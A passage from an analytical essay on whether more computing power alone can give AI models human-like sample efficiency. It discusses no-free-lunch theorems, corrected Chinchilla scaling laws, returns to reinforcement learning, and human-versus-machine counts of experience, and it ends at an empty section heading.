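The factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> explains why. A machine that does 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second performs about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 2<sup>88</sup>, in ten years. If testing a program took only one operation, far fewer than it really would, the machine could try every program of up to about 88 bits, the length of eleven typed characters. A thousand times more hardware adds about ten bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is roughly a thousand. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe can have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations in its history, enough to try every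 program of up to about 399 bits, or fifty characters.

| Search budget | Operations | Longest programs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for ten years | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 88 bits |
| The same with a thousand times the hardware | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 98 bits |
| Colossus 2 at peak speed for ten years | 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 99 bits |
| Cotra's estimate for all of evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 136 bits |
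| Lloyd's limit for the universe | 10<sup>120</sup> | 399 bits |

Even with training compute growing fivefold a year, the length of program that a blind search can find grows by only a little over two bits a year. Such a search will never find a program of a thousand bits, which is perhaps two or three lines of code.

This rules out blind search, which nobody uses for serious problems, but it is much weaker evidence about compute in general. ResNet-152, the image classifier in Carlsmith's example, took about 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train. A blind search with that budget could try every combination of about 63 bits, whereas backpropagation used it to set tens of millions of parameters, because each error showed which way to adjust each one. Evolution also used its 10<sup>41</sup> operations to find far more than the 136 bits that blind search could cover, by keeping what worked and changing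 it a little at a time. Genewein and colleagues argue that giving brute-force search more compute fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress in AI has come from better priors and from shortcuts that shrink the search. What a given amount of compute can achieve depends very heavily on the technique.

### Compute cannot supply missing information

Even an infinitely fast learner needs a source of information. Suppose objects can be large or small, red or blue, round or square, and striped or plain, which gives 16 kinds of object. A concept labels each kind "yes" or "no", so there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible concepts.

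A learner without a prior treats all 65,536 concepts as equally likely. Each label rules out half of those that remain. After ten labels 64 concepts remain, and for every kind of object still unlabelled, 32 of them give "yes" and 32 "no". After fifteen labels two remain, and they disagree about the sixteenth object. The learner therefore needs all 16 labels, and it never does better than a coin toss on an object it has not seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by counting. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* inputs already labelled, k<sup>n−m</sup> functions still fit, and they divide equally among the possible answers for any new input.

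Now suppose the learner knows that the concept is a simple conjunction, such as "large and red". Each feature must be present, must be absent or does not matter, which leaves 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, candidates. A yes/no answer can at best halve the candidates, from 81 to 41, then 21, 11, 6, 3, 2 and 1. No way of choosing questions can therefore guarantee the answer in fewer than seven labels. An unlucky learner will need more, for instance when the rule fits just one of the 16 kinds and nearly every label is "no".

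A teacher who knows the rule can do better by choosing the examples. Labelling a large red round striped object and a large red square plain one "yes" shows that shape and pattern do not matter. Labelling a small version and a blue version of the first object "no" shows that size and colour do. Four labels are enough because the teacher's choice of objects also carries information, but the learner can use that information only if it knows in advance that the rule is a conjunction.

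The phrase "large and red" is enough to identify one candidate out of 81, provided that speaker and listener share the words and the listener can already tell large from small and red from blue. Similarly, in the theory of AIXI, Hutter shows formally that giving the learner an explanation at the start lowers the bound on its errors from roughly the length of the shortest program for the environment to the length of the shortest such program given the explanation. If an explanation cut a 100-bit pattern to 10 bits, the limit of 100 mistakes would fall to about 10. This again assumes that the learner can interpret the explanation with a short program.

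No hardware lowers these minimums. Colossus 2 would need as many labels as a pocket calculator, which can keep track of 81 candidates. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the stronger result that no small program can create information about the data it has to predict, even with random numbers.

A learner can also have enough information but too little computing time. Hutter gives the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. The public key determines the secret one, and a very short program could decrypt everything by finding the public key's prime factors, so AIXI would need hardly any examples. On a real computer, that program could run for longer than anyone can wait. More chips help with problems like this one, but they can't replace missing data when a learner has seen ten labels and needs sixteen.

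### No free lunch

The four-feature example is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen. For yes/no questions, the average is 50% both for an elaborate learner with a supercomputer and for one that always answers "no".

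Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates how odd the result is with two scientists. Both test the same set of learning methods on data held back from training, but the first adopts the method with the lowest error and the second adopts the one with the highest. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two scientists do equally well. Preferring the first scientist therefore requires an assumption about the world, which nobody has managed to state precisely.

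The no-free-lunch theorems don't prove that a general-purpose learner is impossible, though *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that people often cite them as proof. Wolpert stresses that weighting all problems equally is a mathematical tool and that he does not propose it as a description of the world. His more useful result is a formula that multiplies how well a learner does on each problem by how likely that problem is to come up, then adds the results to get the learner's overall performance. Learners therefore succeed when they are good at the problems they actually meet. More compute doesn't help a learner with no prior at all, but it can help a great deal when the learner's prior suits its world.

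### A structured world

One reply is that possible worlds are not all equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter think that treating them as equally likely is absurd for practical purposes. After a lifetime of seeing only black ravens, nobody seriously thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. If patterns that short programs can produce are more likely in the real world, then a general preference for short programs will work in very different fields.

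*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on real data. A random list of labels cannot be compressed much. The researchers trained networks on standard collections of tables and pictures and used them to compress the labels. For most collections, the result was far shorter than the plain list. They also took tables about airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged the columns as if they were pixels, and gave them to convolutional networks, whose prior is meant for images and should have been useless here. The networks still fitted the true labels more readily than random ones, and the researchers proved limits on their error that accounted for most of their success on new cases. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, favoured number sequences with simple rules, and larger versions did so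 more strongly. Even untrained networks with random parameters had the same preference.

This is good evidence that one learner can serve many fields, though the test is somewhat biased towards that conclusion. People collect and publish data in which they expect to find patterns, so standard collections under-represent data without them.

Wolpert answers that such arguments replace one assumption with another. Even if some problems are more likely than others, a learner gains an advantage only if it suits the likely ones. An argument from short programs assumes a preference for short programs, which is consistent with his theorems. He is right about the logic, and Goldblum and colleagues need not disagree, since their claim is about the world people live in. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can justify the preference for short programs without relying on past success.

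Ebtekar and colleagues show that past success cannot be the ultimate source of a prior, because learning which prior to use is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to every input, where a wrong response is fatal. If every possible set of responses is equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution therefore needed an initial bias, and they suggest that chemistry supplied one, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

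Solomonoff's preference for short programs also depends on the choice of universal computer, because a program's length differs from one computer to another, as a sentence's length differs between languages. Translating between two computers takes a program of fixed length, so the difference fades as data accumulate. But Sterkenburg notes that, for a given sequence, the probabilities two computers assign can differ by any factor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes a similar criticism and concludes that the method does not provide a universal prior. The objection matters a great deal for human-level learning, which requires learning from a few examples. If the translation takes 500 bits, a badly chosen computer could make 500 extra mistakes before the difference stopped mattering. A child learns the word "zebra" with far fewer mistakes. Ebtekar and colleagues propose starting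 from a computer with access to everything the learner already knows, including existing software and text. With that change, the method starts with a lot of knowledge and relies heavily on it.

### Training as an approximation

Language models may already approximate the ideal predictor, because pretraining rewards them for any regularity they can use. Genewein and colleagues regard pretraining as a limited approximation that improves with scale. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives this view some mathematical support, arguing that the common practice of keeping a network's parameters small during training already amounts to a strong preference for short programs. If so, a larger network with more data would be a better version of the same general learner, and more compute could greatly increase what today's technique can learn.

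That would count against reading B of the objection, and the theory gives no reason to rule it out. Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to pushing current methods past human level, but they call the arguments incomplete and list continual learning and robust planning as current weaknesses. They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with a network design and its training procedure. A trained model can look like a fast learner because of what it has already learned from its data.

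Theory gives even stronger support to the idea that compute could find the missing technique, which reading C denies. Researchers designed the transformer, the network behind today's language models, largely by reasoning and by experimenting on existing data. Ebtekar and colleagues take this to mean that someone could in principle have derived it from what people knew in 1960, and suggest that with infinite compute even Plato might have found it. With finite compute, success depends on how well people or machines can guide the search. Researchers have had to measure by experiment how fast real networks improve as they grow, since the theorems give no rate.

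## What happens when compute grows and the technique stays fixed

For language models, researchers measure that rate by recording how the *loss* changes as the network and the training text grow. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over text it has not seen. A model that always narrowed the next token down to about seven equally likely candidates would have a loss of about 2, because e<sup>2</sup> is about 7.4.

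### The experiments behind the scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The loss fell smoothly as the models and the amount of text grew, with no sign of levelling off at the largest sizes. With enough text, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

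They also found that larger networks were more sample-efficient, reaching a given loss with less text. If that trend continued far enough, size alone would let machines learn from as little text as people do, so this finding counts directly against reading B. They therefore advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was bad advice. They trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Training programs make smaller updates as a run goes on, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for shrinking them in every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. When the schedule matched the length of each run, the best plan was to enlarge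 the network and the training text in equal proportion.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared two models trained with the same compute. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

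They summarised all their runs in one formula:

L = E + A / N<sup>a</sup> + B / D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

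Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot into a loss. The published constants fitted these runs badly and implied a best ratio of 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The published margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the Chinchilla paper had rounded the constants. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which give a best ratio of about 20.

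If a developer always splits the compute in the best way, the formula reduces to a relation between loss and compute alone. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) derives this relation. The avoidable loss, meaning the part above E, is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is about −0.18 with the corrected constants. The avoidable loss keeps falling as compute grows, but ten times the compute removes only about a third of it, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

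### How the laws have held up

Researchers still use the formula in 2026, with corrections. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested its assumption that network size and the amount of text affect the loss independently. They used 404 runs from an earlier project called Farseer and 134 runs of their own at Meta. Increasing size and text together lowered the loss by more than the formula's two separate penalties allow. The formula was accurate in the middle of the range and least accurate when the network was very large or very small for the amount of text. Their corrected version raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k, with fitted values between 0.31 and 0.45. Setting k = 1 gives the original Chinchilla formula. The change cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

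The best ratio of text to parameters is less stable than the rule of thumb suggests. It fell as compute grew in the Farseer runs, but rose according to the formula fitted to Meta's own runs. Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a small network trained on far more text takes less compute to run afterwards.

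In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for the shape of the curves. They treat a body of text as a collection of separate patterns, a few common and very many rare. A network learns the common ones first, and more parameters, text or compute lets it learn rarer ones. In this model, the avoidable loss is the combined frequency of the patterns the network has not learned.

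Their model also includes *m*, the number of times a learner must see a pattern to learn it. A learner that must see each pattern ten times needs ten times as much text as one that must see it once, but the exponent is the same for both. The model is only a sketch, because real patterns overlap. Still, it suggests that one advantage people could have is a lower *m*, which is a property of the learner that extra chips do not change.

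### A network of unlimited size

The formula makes it possible to ask how much text an enormous network could save. A developer who has found the best split of compute between size and text gains nothing by shifting a little from one to the other. That balance holds when

a × A / N<sup>a</sup> = b × B / D<sup>b</sup>

so the size penalty is b/a times the text penalty, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B / D<sup>b</sup>. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the developer can cut the text from D to a smaller amount D′ until the text penalty alone has grown to the old total. Solving for the saving gives

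D / D′ = (1 + b/a)<sup>1/b</sup>

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. With the corrected constants it is about 7.1. Even an infinitely large network, with all the compute needed to train it, would need at least about a seventh of the text to reach the same loss. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in network size. By the corrected formula, a network ten times as large needs 3.5 times less text, and one a hundred times as large needs 5.3 times less.

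Videau's repair allows a check on this. It raises the sum in the old formula to a power, so two combinations of size and text that gave equal results before still do. The saving therefore depends on a and b in the same way, and only their fitted values change.

| Formula and runs | a | b | Largest possible saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
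| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, old formula, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues, old formula, Meta runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, repaired formula, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, repaired formula, Meta runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this result to argue against scaling in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). Patel was answering people who expect models to reach human sample efficiency once they are ten or a hundred times larger, because the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and a leading model has perhaps 5 trillion parameters. Patel estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than these models, so a one-time reduction of about tenfold leaves nearly all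 of the gap. Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

By his own figures, the saving falls far short. A model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens is exactly at the ratio of 20. Dividing the text by 7.1 leaves 14 trillion tokens, about 70,000 times the roughly 200 million that Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood. Making the model twenty times larger, to match the synapse count, would cut the training text by only a factor of four.

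The saving in text depends on the starting point. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want cheap models now train on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, unlimited size would cut the text that such a small, heavily trained network needs by a factor of about 150. However, that baseline uses text wastefully on purpose, and people usually compare the largest models with the brain.

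### Where the calculation is weak

The formula is least reliable as the network grows toward infinite size. Besiroglu's team left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. Those runs had the largest networks relative to their training text, so the saving may be smaller in practice than the formula allows.

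Kim's team at Stanford University tested the limit more directly by training networks on a fixed 200 million tokens of text with unlimited compute. That amount of text happens to equal Patel's figure for a person's childhood. The team chose this setup because they expect developers to run short of text, since the compute used for pretraining has been growing fourfold a year and the supply of web text by 3%. With the standard technique, extra compute soon stopped helping. Repeating the text too many times made the networks worse on new text, because they had begun to memorise the training text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

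Two changes made the extra compute useful again. The first was to strengthen the slight pull that training programs usually apply to keep the parameters small. The team found that their largest networks needed a pull more than 30 times stronger than normal, and with it the loss fell steadily as the network grew. The second was to train several networks separately and combine their predictions.

| Technique, on 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Equivalent number of candidates per token | Text the standard technique would need |
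|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 43 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger pull on parameters | 3.43 | 31 | 2.29 times as much |
| Stronger pull and combined networks | 3.17 | 24 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to unlimited size. The best combination that Kim and colleagues trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what one network would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. They also trained a single network of 300 million parameters on real text mixed with text written by eight networks of the same size. It kept 83% of the benefit of combining them, so the finished model does not have to be large.

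qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a set of networks, with 18 billion parameters in total, that learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from a billion. The developers reached this tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks.

These results support reading B in its strict form, since compute stopped helping until someone changed the technique. They also show that simple changes were enough to make compute useful again, which weighs against the view that the missing technique must be a deep discovery. But the gains are small compared with the gap. When Kim's team extended their curves to unlimited text, all three techniques approached a loss of about 1.9, equivalent to seven candidates. Infinite compute on 200 million tokens would still leave 24 candidates. The three curves also fell at nearly the same rate, so the better techniques reduce the text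 needed by a constant factor, however much text there is.

#### Gwern's proposal

A bolder possibility is that very large networks could generalise as people do if developers trained them very differently. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern, argues that today's models learn cautiously and memorise a great deal, while brains perform poorly at first but reach a better general solution as a result. Gwern proposes training networks with trillions of parameters, far more than their text seems to need, on a small, carefully filtered body of text, using very large updates whose size rises and falls in cycles. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little. The large updates would then move, or "catapult", it to a solution that works well on unfamiliar cases.

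The idea draws on *grokking*, in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later, fairly suddenly, starts to get new ones right. A smooth curve fitted to ordinary runs would not show such a change, so Patel's calculation cannot rule it out. Gwern suggests testing the idea on arithmetic and small pictures, and rates it "unlikely" to be right.

Kim's results give Gwern's proposal mixed support. They confirm that very large networks can keep improving on little text if the training is right. But the loss was already within about 0.04 of its limit at 1.4 billion parameters, so making the network a thousand times larger would have gained almost nothing. For Gwern's network to succeed, its loss would have to follow a different curve. Success would not refute reading B either, because Gwern changes both the update rule and the choice of text. It would show that the right technique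 needs a great deal of hardware.

#### Predicting text and learning afterwards

The most serious weakness is that the formula measures how much text a network needs to get from random parameters to a certain loss, rather than how quickly it can learn new skills once trained. A model that was extremely wasteful to train could still learn quickly afterwards.

A model's loss is also a poor guide to its abilities. By the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss should be about 1.97, and a perfect model with unlimited text would reach 1.82. That is roughly the difference between choosing each token from seven equally likely candidates and choosing from six, and nobody can tell from those numbers what a model would be able to do. The floor, E, is uncertain too. On the same Farseer runs, the old formula puts it at 0.45 and the repaired one at 0.03. Lu cautions that the law relates changes in loss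 to changes in compute and does not guarantee any level of capability.

Experience with the GPT models is a reason to take seriously the idea that larger models could become quick learners once trained. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, notes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, by "doing more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales". New abilities appeared that the loss curves had not predicted. Someone who believes in scaling can therefore accept every step of Patel's calculation and still expect larger models to learn quickly. Patel replies that trained models still need large amounts of expert-made material for each new skill. The formula can't show whether that is true, because it is a claim about how trained models behave.

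Given this calculation, a bigger network trained in today's way is very unlikely to reach human-level learning from the amount of text a child gets. The calculation is much weaker evidence for reading B as a whole.

### Different designs at equal compute

If hardware alone determined performance, different designs given the same compute should perform about equally well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for text before 2017. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A transformer can directly access any earlier token in its input. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer, and tuned each one separately.

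The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017, the gap is about 77 times. The two designs therefore scale with different exponents, and a developer who stays with the older LSTM falls further behind with every increase in compute.

Most later changes had no such effect. When the team undid four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, including the way it represents token order, the older version needed more compute by a roughly constant factor at every size. Most single changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. In small experiments, the complete set of changes since the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

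The networks were tiny by current standards, and the LSTM had only one layer and none of the later refinements, so the exact figure of 77 is not very reliable. But earlier estimates for the same design change range from 20 to 60, so a large gap is credible.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, also found that ten designs, including several variants of the transformer, improved at different rates as they grew, and that the best design at a small size was not always the best at a larger one. Kaplan's finding that shape hardly matters therefore applies within one family of networks, but not to the choice of family.

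This evidence is mixed for reading B. The technique determines how much a given amount of compute lowers the loss, so performance can't be predicted from the amount of hardware alone. But the LSTM kept improving throughout. Training compute has grown fivefold a year in recent years, and at that rate a factor of 77 takes less than three years. The worse design needed more time to reach a given loss but could still reach it, at least within the range that anyone has tested. If the difference between machines and people were of this kind, more compute could make up for it. The evidence on text is less encouraging because the formula there has a limit that more compute cannot pass.

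### Returns to reinforcement learning

Since late 2024 developers have put much of their extra compute into reinforcement learning. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares training OpenAI's reasoning models with more reinforcement learning to giving the finished models more *inference* compute, which lets them write out longer chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had published charts of both for its model o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. If that trend held, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later charts for the next model, o3, fitted the same pattern.

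Ord's explanation resembles Turing's point about rewards and punishments. A model that writes thousands of tokens and receives one mark at the end gets far less information per unit of compute than one corrected at every token, as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning produced large gains at first because it started from almost no compute. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A tenfold increase from that level adds relatively little to total training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, each further tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five.

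Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers. It treats the figure of 10,000 with caution because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. In separate experiments, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at much less compute than OpenAI used. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also reports that different methods level off at different heights as compute grows, so the return on hardware depends on the technique.

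The number of tokens needed to reach a given score has also fallen quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% right on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Models kept improving rapidly in mathematics through 2026, which suggests that gains from this kind of training were not nearly over. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods and training tasks.

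Later controlled experiments produced a curve with the same shape as Ord's, though not the same slope. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added the same amount to a model's score. A model's performance after this training depended strongly on its pretraining loss, with lower loss giving better results. The loss in the scaling laws therefore has some connection to later abilities, even if nobody can convert one into the other.

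Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Qwen with 14 billion parameters and Gemma with 12 billion, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests the training raised one model's score and lowered the other's. The team also gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem. In the most common pattern, training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, training raised both figures for Qwen, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over all of them.

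Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 original answers checked every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a much faster search. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have found that method. Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which training only changes how often a network uses strategies it already has.

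If that is right, this kind of reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and more of it would make the model more reliable but not a better learner. That would support reading B, but only weakly, because 200 rounds of training on a medium-sized model is very little compared with what the leading companies run, and they train on a far wider range of tasks.

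## How much experience humans and machines need

Scaling curves compare networks with each other. To compare a network with a person, researchers count how much experience each needed to reach a given level of skill. Machines need far more by every raw count, but researchers disagree about how much of the gap would remain if the count included everything a person brings to the task.

### The raw counts

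In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens while growing up, assuming about 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. Reaching that total by 18 would take some fifteen hours a day at that rate, so the estimate is probably too high. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, but it is 50,000-fold at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

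Driving shows a similar gap. A learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to get a licence. Waymo's robotaxis have covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the real miles come to 6.7 million hours, about 130,000 times the learner's practice. Patel argues that the gap is still three to four orders of magnitude if the teenager's sixteen years of seeing and moving count as training. His estimate fits Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's real miles. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and Waymo's real miles amount to only about 70 times that. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised system, about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours at the same average speed. Mileage also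 probably overstates how much the networks learned from, since most miles are uneventful.

Patel notes that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced a robot that can do complex, open-ended work. The comparison is loose because the person already knows how to see, plan and grasp, and only has to learn the controls.

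The best-known older example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first imitated 971,000 human games, about 18.5 years of play, and then played against versions of itself. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts this second stage at 60,000 years. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, calculates about 13,300 years from AlphaStar's settings. Twelve training setups each generated about 25,000 steps a second for 44 days, and each step covered 0.369 seconds of game time. The lower figure seems safer because anyone can check the calculation. Bouchard allows a professional player 23 years of practice, which assumes sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35. Even against that unrealistically high allowance, AlphaStar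 needed about 580 times as much practice by the lower estimate.

| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million tokens | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Driving, practice only | 50 hours | 6.7 million hours (Waymo's real miles) | 130,000 |
| Driving, with the learner's whole life | 93,000 hours | 6.7 million hours | 70 |
| StarCraft II | 23 years (a large overestimate) | 13,300 years | 580 |

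The two rows on driving differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, and the only change is what counts as the learner's experience.

### What people already know

According to the LessWrong essay, most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A network usually starts from random parameters, while a person comes to a new task after years of learning to see, move and talk. On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours of lessons is adapting nearly two decades of pretraining. If so, sample efficiency means little unless one also states the learner's prior.

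Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a video game. They built a small browser game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions with the same layout, rules and shortest route, but changed the pictures or controls in each to remove one thing that players normally rely on. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish quickly using the arrow keys.

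| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity sideways, or arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects replaced with plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textured like the platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
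| Every platform and ladder with a different look | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects removed | 20 minutes |

In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks. In the hardest version people died forty times on average, wandered almost at random, and often gave up, so the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route.

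The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the team tested machines on a simpler one. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the researchers changed the pictures. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for surprise needed about 4 million presses for either version. In further variants, the program was slower only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and it then needed roughly twice as many presses. Dubey and colleagues attributed this to its convolutional network, whose design assumes that things that look alike behave alike.

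Priors explain part of the human advantage, but probably not all of it. The machine needed about 1,300 times as many presses as people did on the simpler game. Removing all the visual cues from the larger game slowed people about elevenfold. If the same factor applied to the simpler game, people without those cues would still be more than a hundred times as efficient as the machine. Priors probably contribute more than a factor of eleven, because the players still knew about gravity, arrow keys and what games are for, and the average excluded those who quit. The researchers struggled badly with a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

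Strong priors can also mislead. In another test, the team hid rewards in empty parts of the screen and placed a princess in plain view. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

A well-chosen prior can also make a modest program learn quickly. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum introduced a test based on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A participant saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among twenty from its alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, a deep convolutional network 13.5%, and the team's own program 3.3%. The program treated each character as a short procedure for drawing it, and had learned from other alphabets how pen strokes usually go.

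When the same team reviewed the field in 2019, neural networks had improved a lot at this matching task, though researchers had often used easier versions of it. There was less progress on the four other tasks, such as drawing a new example of a character or inventing one that fits an alphabet, and the team judged machines still far from human-like concept learning. The review is too old to show whether that is true of current models. The 2015 result still matters for hardware forecasts because the program's lower error came from its assumptions about characters, not from more computing.

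### The senses and the genome

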